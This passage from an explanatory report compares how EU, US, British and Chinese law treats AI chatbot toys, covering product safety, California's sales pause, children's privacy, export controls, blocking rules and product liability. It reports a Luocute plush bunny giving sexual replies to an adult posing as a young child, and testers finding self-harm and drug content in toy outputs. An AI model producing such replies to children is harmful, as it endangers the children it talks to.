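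On 24 November 2026 the federal district court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's challenge to the CPSC's orders, as the agency announced the next day. Amazon said it was "reviewing our options" and had already carried out many of the remedies, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). An appeal is possible.

The ruling would help if Amazon stored a dangerous bear in Ohio for a Chinese seller. It would not obviously help if the seller posted the bear from Shenzhen, because Amazon would never have received it. EU legislation already covers the warehouse case by making a company that provides fulfilment services in the EU the responsible person if nobody else qualifies.

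### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 became law in July 2025. It contains few product rules of its own. Instead it lets ministers make them, including rules for online marketplaces and for software in physical products. Until ministers use those powers, older law applies, mainly the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 and the Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011. These bind British manufacturers, importers and distributors, but they do not require a British responsible person for every toy that a foreign seller posts to a family. (Northern Ireland follows the EU's product rules under its post-Brexit arrangements.)

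If companies sold the bear in the same three ways in each market, these local companies would have the main safety duties:

| | EU | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: local retailer imports the maker's brand | Retailer, as importer | Retailer, as manufacturer | Retailer, as importer |
| Variant B: local retailer imports under its own brand | Retailer, as manufacturer | Retailer, as manufacturer | Retailer, as manufacturer |
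| Variant C: foreign seller posts it to the buyer | The maker's representative, if it has one; the marketplace has limited duties | Often nobody | Often nobody |

### The Luocute bunny

On 6 November 2026, Mortimer reported in the online newspaper *Byline Times* on a plush bunny under the Luocute name, on sale in Britain on Amazon UK and eBay for children aged three and up. Its description promised conversation in 66 languages and "voice cloning", so that it could speak in a parent's voice. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children had an adult talk to the bunny as a young child might. It gave sexual replies, including a suggestion that the child could consent to being touched for pleasure.

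Campaigners found no evidence of safety testing for at least 28 AI toys, including the bunny. The toys may still have been tested, since manufacturers don't have to publish their technical files, but parents had no way to tell.

The UK government said it was "urgently investigating", and Amazon and eBay also investigated. Amazon began removing the bunny after *Byline Times* asked about it. In a follow-up article on 27 November, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, Mortimer (2026) reported that, according to campaigners, Amazon had also reprinted its children's Christmas catalogue without a page of AI toys. But the parents' group Set@16 said the bunny had been off sale for only about 48 hours. It came back under a different seller, and Amazon removed that listing too, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop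 AI Toys* (2026).

Removing one listing did little as long as another seller could offer the same bunny. On 20 November, campaigners delivered a letter to Downing Street in which 52 MPs and peers asked the Business Secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys until they were proven safe. Three days later, more than 150 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay. They objected to withdrawing such toys "one at a time after harm is found" and asked for refunds for existing buyers.

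The marketplaces then went further than the law required. In early December, Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, according to the campaign group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon said brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay said Amazon had missed a few toys and had not explained how it would approve others.

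On 4 December eBay banned children's toys that connect to a companion chatbot from all its sites, while Amazon's removals covered only the US and Canada, according to *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). eBay's new policy therefore gave British families more protection than Amazon's, even though both companies' UK sites had sold the Luocute bunny. Either company can change its policy without asking a regulator.

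### Whether safety law covers what a toy says

Toy regulators are used to physical hazards. A typical UK notice, *Product Safety Report* (2026), concerns a toy dog whose eyes come off and fit inside a small parts cylinder, a gauge for objects a young child could choke on. Officials rejected the import at the border and Amazon removed the listing. Unlike the cylinder test, a test of a chatbot may give different results when repeated, and the model developer can change the model after the laboratory has finished testing.

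The bear's words can hurt a child in two ways. They might lead to an injury, such as a burn after the bear tells the child where to find matches, or the conversation itself might do harm, for example by being sexual or frightening.

A burn is the easier case. EU toy law already requires that toys not endanger health or safety in foreseeable use, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children", and British law has kept much the same test. A four-year-old who follows a toy bear's directions is behaving foreseeably. US safety law covers risks of death, personal injury, and serious or frequent illness. The CPSC could treat the bear's answer as a defect that causes burns, though the manufacturer would argue that the matches caused the burns and that an adult should have put the matches away.

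Harm from the conversation alone is harder to fit into product safety law, and the EU goes furthest in covering it. The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps in the toy rules, and its preamble recognises that connected products can endanger children's mental health. Safety assessments must also consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, a description that fits chatbots fairly well. The Toy Safety Regulation will make mental health an explicit part of the assessment for connected toys. That duty does not bind makers until August 2030, although Stan describes it as one they already have.

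European authorities have acted against connected products for children without waiting for a physical injury. In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, as a concealed listening device and asked parents to disable theirs. In 2019, Iceland used the EU alert system to report a children's smartwatch that strangers could use to locate and contact the wearer. Both cases concerned insecure or hidden connections, which is very different from banning a toy for the answers it gives.

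The CPSC has taken a narrower view. When it asked for comments on connected products in 2018, it said it did not regard privacy and data security as product hazards it should address. The harm from a bear that talks about sex but gives no dangerous instructions would be hard to fit within the agency's definition of injury.

Legislators evidently doubt that existing law is enough for AI toys. The UK government asked for evidence on how toy safety rules should cover AI, in a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026. In the US, AI Directory reports a federal bill, the AI Children's Toy Safety Act, and a Maryland bill that would require safety checks and privacy rules.

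There is evidence of a problem for such laws to address, but it is stronger on what AI toys say than on how this affects children. Common Sense Media tested AI toys and found that 27% of their outputs were inappropriate for children, including content about self-harm and drugs. Testers who try to provoke bad answers will get more of them than a typical child would, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary play. Cambridge researchers observed young children with AI toys and found that the toys could misunderstand them and respond badly to their emotions, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). They also thought such toys could support language development. One part of the work involved only 14 children aged three to five, too few to measure lasting harm.

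### California's pause on AI chatbot toys

California is suspending sales of all toys that include a companion chatbot, which avoids the question of which answers make a toy unsafe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 in September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits manufacturing these toys, selling them, keeping them for sale or offering them to a retailer.

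The law uses the definition of a companion chatbot in the state's 2025 law, which covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It might therefore not cover a toy that answers each question but stores nothing about the child afterward.

The final version defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The June draft set the age limit at 18 and considered only what the manufacturer designed or intended. Because the final version also covers marketing, sellers should find it hard to rely on the 16-to-18 age setting found in many Amazon listings when the rest of the page advertises a toy for toddlers.

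The law plainly binds a Californian toymaker and any shop that sells the bear in California. It should also bind a Shenzhen company that sells directly to Californian families. It has no express exception for exports, so a factory in California apparently couldn't make the bear even for German buyers. It doesn't ordinarily cover manufacturing in Shenzhen for sale in Germany.

It is less clear whether a marketplace "sells" a toy that another company lists, but Amazon said it would not sell these toys in California once the law applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. The model developer neither makes nor sells a toy by providing API access. A Californian developer could therefore keep supplying the model for a talking toy bear in Leipzig, even though no shop in California may sell that bear.

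According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. That could be expensive for a retailer with thousands of sales in the state, but it may have very little effect on a seller with no assets in the United States.

New York has a similar law with a different age limit. For five years from 22 February 2027, it suspends the manufacture, distribution and sale of certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. So a toy for 14-year-olds could be illegal in California but legal in New York.

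### When the child's voice goes to a foreign server

A connected bear also collects recordings of a child. The main US federal rule on this is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA), which protects children under 13 and is enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A recording of a child's voice is personal information under the rule, and the "operator" of an online service directed at children generally needs verifiable parental consent before collecting it.

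Under COPPA, the operator is whoever runs the service and collects the information or has another company collect it. For a bear on sale in the US, that is the hardware maker in Shenzhen. The FTC says foreign services must comply if they are directed at children in the US, so moving the server abroad does not avoid the rule. It also applies COPPA to American services that collect information from children in other countries. If the Californian company ran the bear's whole service itself, it could owe COPPA duties even for the child in Leipzig.

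The other companies have fewer duties:

- **A transcription contractor** that only processes recordings for the hardware maker does not ordinarily become an operator, but the hardware maker must make sure that it can keep them secure.
- **The model developer** usually receives text, not recordings, and is probably not an operator on that basis alone. If it wants to train its models on the children's personal information, the hardware maker needs separate consent from parents under amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026.
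- **A retailer** that only sells the bear does not collect the child's data, so it owes nothing under COPPA.

An exception covers a recording that a company uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes at once. A hardware maker that keeps recordings to improve its bear cannot rely on this exception. Consent to recordings also would not cover everything a toy collects. PIRG's testers found that one toy took photographs even when a setting to prevent this was switched on.

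The US government has already enforced COPPA against a company much like the one in the example. In September 2025 it sued Apitor, a Shenzhen maker of robot toys, because its app let a Chinese software company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Apitor settled for a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because the company could not pay.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which would cover the recordings from Leipzig, generally requires a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU to appoint a representative there. COPPA does not require a foreign operator to appoint a representative in the US, nor does it make a local importer answer for that operator.

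### Test purchases and sellers who do not cooperate

Investigators easily find illegal products on online marketplaces. The British consumer group Which? bought 23 toys from sites including AliExpress, Temu and eBay, and reported in *Over 90% of toys we bought from online marketplaces 'illegal' to sell* that more than 90% were illegal to sell in the UK and 12 had serious safety problems. In 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, reported that none of the 19 toys it had bought on Temu fully complied with EU rules. Its members compete with those sellers, so it had a reason to look for failures.

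Official tests have had similar results. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards found that 81% of the marketplace products it targeted between October 2021 and September 2022 broke the rules, according to a Which? policy paper. Inspectors target products they already suspect. These figures show that illegal toys are easy to find and that many get past whatever checks the marketplaces make, but they don't measure what share of all marketplace toys is illegal.

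Known hazards can stay on sale despite warnings. Retail Gazette's *Amazon, Etsy and TikTok Shop remove dangerous baby products after Which? probe* (July 2026) reported that Which? had found 150 potentially dangerous baby products on eight marketplaces. They included 54 self-feeding devices, a type of product that the UK regulator had told people in 2022 not to use. Which? has also posed as a seller, listed an officially recalled product, and then listed it again.

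In the EU, national authorities sent 4,137 alerts through Safety Gate in 2024, the most since the system began in 2003, and 15% were for toys. The record could reflect more dangerous products or more inspections. An alert lets 30 countries (the EU's members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) look for the same product, but it does not give any of them power over the factory that made it.

American regulators usually negotiate a recall with the company responsible. When a foreign seller refuses or does not answer, the CPSC can warn the public without the seller's cooperation. In late 2023 it told people to stop using magnetic toys that a Chinese seller called Doraemon offered on Amazon. It cited seven deaths from swallowing magnets of this type, whoever sold them. A warning may prevent injuries, but unlike a recall it does not oblige the seller to refund anyone, and buyers who never see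 it may keep using the product.

The US government can also ask a court to block a product. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes its attempt to use a rarely used provision of consumer protection law to stop imports and sales of Lakkzoom water heaters, which have allegedly started hundreds of home fires. A ban could stop new heaters at the border without the seller's cooperation, but somebody would still have to find the ones already in use and pay for refunds.

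## Export controls and import bans: laws that follow the parts

The US government wants to stop Lakkzoom heaters at the border because they may start fires. Other trade laws can stop a safe product because of where one of its parts came from or who might use it. An export control restricts what leaves a country and who may receive it. An import ban on national security grounds keeps out products with parts or software from a distrusted country.

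These laws apply to a chip, a model or a piece of technical knowledge, so they can bind a company with no office in the country that passed them. If a factory in Shenzhen builds a controlled American chip into a device and ships it to Iran, it may break US law even if it has never dealt with an American. US officials can't arrest anyone in Shenzhen, but they can bar American companies from supplying the factory, which may worry a factory that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

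Export controls and import bans determine whether companies may assemble and ship a product and whom a government punishes for diversion (passing controlled goods to a forbidden country or user). They provide no compensation to an injured buyer.

### How US law reaches a foreign-made device

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Part 734* sets out which items are "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over them. Whether such an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

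The simplest basis for this authority is US origin. An American-made chip stays under the EAR wherever it goes, including a warehouse in Shenzhen. A foreign-made device comes under the EAR if it contains too much controlled American content, or if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it.

The content test usually has a threshold of 25% of the device's value. For a few countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and Cuba, the threshold is 10%. Only controlled content counts, which roughly means American parts that would need a licence if sent to the same destination on their own. BIS treats a part as incorporated if the device needs it to function, sales of the device customarily include it, and it is shipped with the device.

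Suppose a Shenzhen company builds a small home robot and sells it for $100:

| Component | Value | Counts as controlled US content? |
|---|---|---|
| American processor that needs a licence for the destination | $30 | Yes |
| American memory chip that needs no licence for the destination | $12 | No |
| Design work by a Californian firm | $8 | No, because design technology is not part of the device |
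| Chinese parts, assembly and profit | $50 | No |

The controlled share is $30 ÷ $100, or 30%. That is above 25%, so the robot is subject to the EAR and the company has to check whether it needs a licence. Adding up everything American would wrongly give 50%.

The result depends on the price and the destination. If the same robot sold for $120, the share would be exactly 25% and the robot would be exempt, because the rule covers only devices above the threshold. For the robot to be exempt when shipped to Iran, the price would have to reach $300. If the processor needs no licence for Germany, a robot shipped to Leipzig has no controlled content. BIS leaves this calculation to companies.

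The talking bear almost certainly falls below the threshold. Its cheap chip probably needs no licence for Germany, and the language model, which may be the most valuable American contribution, stays on a server in California and so isn't shipped with the bear. The threshold doesn't apply to American software that the hardware maker sends separately, such as a later update. That software is itself subject to the EAR, though most ordinary software still wouldn't need a licence.

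Some items have no threshold, so any controlled American content brings them under US export controls. These include certain powerful computers with controlled American chips, and foreign military equipment bound for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

### Foreign products without American parts

A device can also come under the EAR with no American components. Many advanced chips come from Asian factories that use American machines and design software. Such a chip would score 0% on the content test. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can still control it if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Equipment for testing chips can count as essential.

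Most versions of the rule apply only to certain destinations or customers, such as those on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that exporters can supply only with a licence. But the version for advanced AI chips applies to every destination, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A dealer in Singapore who sells a Taiwanese-made AI chip to a data centre in Malaysia may therefore need the US government's permission, even though no American takes part in the sale.

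In May 2025 BIS warned industry that even using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or make the chips. Possible penalties included prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. So if the Shenzhen hardware maker ran an open-weight model on Huawei chips in its own city, BIS could in principle accuse it of breaking US law, though punishing it would be much harder.

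### Current US rules on chips, model weights and API access

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the weights (trained parameters) of some AI models. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

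The rule remained in place for another 18 months before it was formally rescinded, and the legal basis for the announcement was weak. Holland & Knight (2026) report that on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's press release was itself a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The office could not make BIS enforce anything, so the finding mostly added to the confusion.

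In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips to China and moved to case-by-case review with strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The US raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at about the same time. On 31 May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for such chips even if the company is outside China. A Shenzhen toymaker's subsidiary in Frankfurt would therefore need one.

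BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, sets out the current position. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies can avoid the licence requirement by reporting. The rule calls the chips "SI semiconductors" because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language.

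The rule's main change is to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later, and one that already served them before the rule has 90 days to get a licence.

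The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. A toymaker that rented a few chips in Malaysia to run an open-weight model would be far below that. But the data centre may have to add the toymaker's use to that of other Chinese customers, and it must investigate who owns its customers. Some operators may turn away a small toymaker to avoid this work.

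The November rule removed the special export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. If a developer has published weights without restricting their further distribution, the EAR does not cover them. Many "open" licences do carry conditions, so a lawyer would want to read the licence first. Unpublished American weights are presumably still subject to the EAR as US-origin items. Whether the developer needs an export licence to send them abroad would then depend mainly on who receives them and why.

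The EAR do not generally stop a Californian company from selling API access to a toymaker in Shenzhen. The toymaker receives text, while the model and the chips stay in California. The company would have to be more careful if it answered Chinese customers' requests from an overseas data centre, since the November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. It would also have to check the customer against US sanctions lists, and it may refuse Chinese customers under its own policy.

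### China's draft technology catalogue

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

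One part is already binding. Since 16 October, companies in China have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology in the draft. This applies to selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and any deal that gives a foreign company ownership or control of it. It also applies to exports already under way on that date. Companies have to report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. On its face, the rule means companies only have to inform the ministry, not get its permission, but the registrations let the ministry see which deals to look at.

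The draft has technical thresholds for large models. Rong (2026), in *Nowhere to Run Now, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, reports that a model's core technology would be restricted if it meets any one of these:

- training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks among the world's ten most capable.

Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. Rong gives Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as examples. The restriction would apply to ERNIE 5.0 because it is closed and over the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would qualify through its ranking, but it is exempt because anyone can download it under a permissive licence.

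The controls also exclude API access, apps, websites and lightweight models that run on a user's own device, as a ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Technology Catalogue* (2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export, though companies that use their own cloud could get an automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests this distinction could let companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers.

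Suppose a toymaker in Munich wanted to build a toy bear that uses a Chinese AI model. The company could use the model through an API, download an open-weight model or run a small one on a chip in the bear. If it wanted to run an unpublished, restricted model on its own servers in Munich, the Chinese developer would need an export licence.

The ministry also says that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, according to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026). Global Times lists voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices, among the proposed restrictions. The Shenzhen company should still be able to export a finished bear that recognises a child's voice, but licensing the underlying technology to a German competitor could fall under the controls.

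For an AI product, the US rules and the Chinese draft compare roughly as follows:

| What a company sends abroad | US rules | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Finished toy | Usually no licence, unless controlled content or the foreign direct product rule brings one into play | Outside the controls |
| A model's answers, through an API | Generally no licence; possible questions about overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Outside the controls |
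| Published open-weight model | Outside the EAR | Outside the controls |
| Unpublished model for a foreign customer's servers | Depends mainly on the customer and the use | Licence if the model is restricted |
| Advanced AI chip | Licence for China and many other destinations | The draft covers some chip design technology, not finished chips |

China has already blocked a deal between two foreign companies over technology that came from China. Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began to investigate within two weeks, Rong reports, and in April 2026 they prohibited the purchase. By August, Manus had declared itself independent again.

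The authorities used their powers over foreign investment, not the export catalogue, so the case leaves open how the catalogue will work. But it shows that a country may still control technology developed there after the company moves its headquarters abroad.

### The connected-vehicle rule and Waymo's Chinese-built cars

An import ban can also depend on where a part comes from. The clearest American example is the connected-vehicle rule, which BIS adopted in January 2025 because it feared that hostile governments could collect data from cars or control them remotely. The rule bans software with links to China or Russia from a car's communications and automated driving systems starting with model year 2027, and communications hardware with such links starting with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the US, even if they build them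 there.

Yet Americans can already ride in Chinese-built robotaxis. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, buys vehicles from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Kuai Keji's *Americans Can Now Ride in Chinese Electric Cars* (2026), which draws on reports by Electrek and *Forbes*, says that Waymo has imported more than 3,200 of them since 2024. The vehicles arrive without Chinese communications hardware or sensors. Waymo and the car supplier Magna finish them in Mesa, Arizona, by installing Waymo's own driving system. In August 2026 Waymo opened the new taxi, called Ojai, to the general public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

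Zeekr is like the bear's hardware maker, while Waymo develops the AI and runs the service. The cars' bodies, batteries and cabins are Chinese, but the rule covers the systems that communicate and drive. If Waymo has replaced all of those systems, it has a good argument that the cars comply.

The tariff on Chinese electric cars is a separate obstacle, and Waymo pays it. *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (Carscoops, 2026) reports a rate of 127.5%, which more than doubles the import cost. Kuai Keji says each Ojai should still cost less than half as much as the Jaguar robotaxi it replaces.

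The arrangement has critics. Polestar, a Swedish brand in the same Geely group, was blocked under the rule that Waymo has so far worked around. In Fix (2026), *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, an opinion article for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, the car commentator Lauren Fix asks who is checking Waymo's assurance that its American technology makes the cars secure. The question is fair, because the rule relies heavily on declarations by companies and a passenger cannot know whether a Chinese component still connects to the outside world.

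The rule covers only vehicles, so it does not bar talking toys from the US. If Germany adopted a similar rule for toys, using a Californian model would not exempt the bear, because the hardware maker's server in Shenzhen receives everything the child says.

### When Chinese law forbids obeying American law

A company that obeys an American trade restriction may get into trouble in China. In April 2026 China's State Council, its central government, issued two decrees on foreign restrictions, and both took effect immediately.

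Decree 834, of 7 April, concerns supply chains. According to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), Article 15 lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese companies "in violation of normal market transaction principles" or discriminate against them. The authorities can then ban a company from trading with China or dealing with Chinese companies, and stop its staff from working in China. Debevoise thinks China could use the article to retaliate against companies that refuse to sell because of foreign export controls.

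China's Decree 835, of 13 April, is a blocking rule, a law that forbids people or companies to comply with certain foreign measures. The Ministry of Justice leads the decision on whether a foreign measure unlawfully extends a country's jurisdiction beyond its own territory. It considers international law, the foreign country's connection with the conduct, the harm to China or its citizens and companies, and "other factors". Once the ministry has identified such a measure, nobody may implement it or help others to do so.

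Foreign companies that do so can end up on a new "malicious entity list" and face consequences including asset freezes, trade bans and fines. Chinese companies, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign ones, can apply for a waiver, but Debevoise reads the text as offering none to foreign companies themselves.

Suppose the US puts the Shenzhen hardware maker on the Entity List, and its chip supplier is an American company with an office in Shanghai. If the supplier keeps delivering without a licence, it breaks US law. If it stops, China may investigate it under Decree 834. If the Ministry of Justice has also identified the US listing as unlawful, the hardware maker can sue the supplier in a Chinese court for its losses. The EAR do not resolve this conflict, since they expressly leave duties under foreign law in place. Even a contract clause in which the hardware maker promised to obey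 US export law might not protect the supplier in China.

The risk to a supplier depends on what it has in China. A supplier without staff, assets or customers there can probably ignore the decrees. One with a Shanghai office has to worry about its bank account and its employees, perhaps even whether they can leave the country.

China issued its first blocking order soon afterwards, on 2 May 2026. The US had imposed sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners for allegedly taking part in deals involving Iranian oil, and the commerce ministry forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with them. Reed Smith's list of the order's legal bases includes blocking rules from 2021 and the law against foreign sanctions, but not Decree 835. The order is therefore evidence that China is willing to block American measures, but it gives little indication of how officials will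 use the new decree.

The order does not cover AI either, so a Chinese toymaker that follows US chip rules does not breach it. In October, the commerce ministry said it opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That statement is not binding, but China could issue a blocking order for an AI company on the same pattern as the one for the refiners. Debevoise notes that China has used its earlier powers of this kind relatively rarely, which makes the practical risk hard to judge.

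### What a trade restriction means for the family

If investigators found that the hardware maker ran the bear's service on chips that a smuggler had diverted to China, the US might fine the companies involved, but it would keep the money. The finding wouldn't help the family much in a claim over the child's burn. A bear that directs a four-year-old to the matches may comply with every export rule, and a smuggled chip does not make its answers more dangerous.

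Decree 835 gives a right to compensation only to Chinese citizens and organisations that suffer losses because someone applied a foreign measure. The hardware maker might use it to sue its American supplier, but the family in Leipzig couldn't use it.

A trade restriction could also leave the family worse off. If new US sanctions forced the Californian company to close the hardware maker's account, and the hardware maker found no other model, the bear would stop talking. In variants A and B, the German retailer would probably have to refund the price under the Sale of Goods Directive, even though it did not cause the failure. In variant C, the parent would have to ask the Chinese seller for a refund.

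## Compensation: whom an injured buyer can sue, where and under which law

If the bear tells the four-year-old in Leipzig where the matches are and she burns her hand, a refund is little help. Her parents can claim compensation on her behalf, but they need a liable company and a court that can hear the claim, and the result may depend on which country's law the court applies. In variants A and B, the German retailer is liable, and a German court can hear the claim under German law. Variant C also leads to a German court and German law, but there may be no liable company in the EU.

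Suppose the treatment costs €20,000 and a court values the child's pain and scarring at €15,000. Her German health insurer would normally pay the hospital and take over that part of the claim, so the family would sue only for the €15,000.

### The new EU rules and their start date

The main law on liability is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It imposes strict liability, which means that people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving carelessness. It defines software as a product, which lawyers had disputed for years under the 1985 directive it replaces.

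A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's parliament passed a new Product Liability Act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

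Public consultation on the Austrian justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. If Austria misses the deadline, its courts cannot apply the directive directly against a private company. They would have to apply the Austrian act of 1988 and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. Januschewsky advises software companies to act as if the new law were already in force, because the directive leaves Austria little choice about the law's content.

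The new rules cover products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, while the old rules covered those placed before 9 December, so neither covered a product placed on the market that day. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

The EU product rules that apply generally depend on when each individual item reached the market, so two identical bears can fall under different rules. If the retailer supplied a bear to a customer in November 2026, the old rules apply even if the child gets burned in 2028. The old rules also make manufacturers and importers strictly liable, but they give an injured person much less help with proof.

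Software is now a product in its own right, so the family could argue that the new rules cover a model version introduced by an update in 2027, even though they don't cover the bear. No court has decided whether this is correct.

### Which companies are liable

Article 8 of the directive starts with the manufacturer of the defective product. A manufacturer is anyone who develops or makes a product, has it designed or made, or puts its own name on it and so presents itself as the maker. In variant A this is the hardware maker. In variant B the retailer is a manufacturer because of its brand, and the hardware maker is still one because it built the bear. (Under the AI Act, by contrast, the retailer's brand probably means that the hardware maker is not the provider.)

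The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and was within the hardware maker's control. For control, it is enough that the hardware maker authorised or agreed to connecting the component to the bear. The hardware maker is liable for the component too, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the language model was at fault.

If the maker of the product or component is outside the EU, Article 8 adds companies that may be easier to reach:

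- **The importer** is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. The AI Act requires an importer to be in the EU, but the directive's definition does not. The Chinese seller in variant C is therefore probably an importer for liability purposes.
- **The authorised representative**, if the manufacturer has appointed one, is liable too. A small firm that keeps compliance papers for a Chinese toymaker may now have to pay for burns caused by its toys. Such firms will presumably charge more or buy insurance.
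- **The fulfilment service provider** is liable only if there is no importer in the EU and no authorised representative. It must offer at least two of four services: warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. Postal and parcel delivery services do not count. If the bear comes from a rented warehouse in Poland, the warehouse company may be liable, but a courier that flies it in from Shenzhen is not. VerkehrsRundschau's *Produkthaftungsrecht-Reform* warned German freight companies that some of them could fall into this category.

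Distributors, such as shops, are liable only as a fallback. If the family cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, it can ask the distributor to name one of them or the distributor's own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. A shop in Leipzig that bought the bears from an importer in Hamburg can therefore avoid liability by naming the importer.

The same fallback applies to a marketplace, with an extra condition from the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies only if the way the marketplace presents the product or handles the sale would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or a trader it controls, is the supplier. A page covered in the marketplace's own branding and guarantees might meet that condition, but one that prominently names a Shenzhen shop as the seller probably would not.

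Even then, the marketplace can avoid liability by naming a suitable company in time. It is not entirely clear whether the Chinese seller would qualify, because Article 8 lets a distributor name its own supplier and does not specify where that supplier must be. The preamble suggests that the company must be in the EU, which makes more sense because the fallback exists for cases where the buyer can reach nobody else.

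Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer. This would include a German company that got abandoned bears working again with a different language model and resold them.

### Whether a model behind an API is a component

The Californian company answers requests from the hardware maker's server and never sends anything to Germany. To hold it liable as a component maker, the family has to show that the model is legally part of the bear.

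A "component" can be intangible, and the term includes a "related service", meaning a digital service that is integrated into or connected with a product and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A talking bear cannot hold a conversation without a language model, so the model seems to be a related service.

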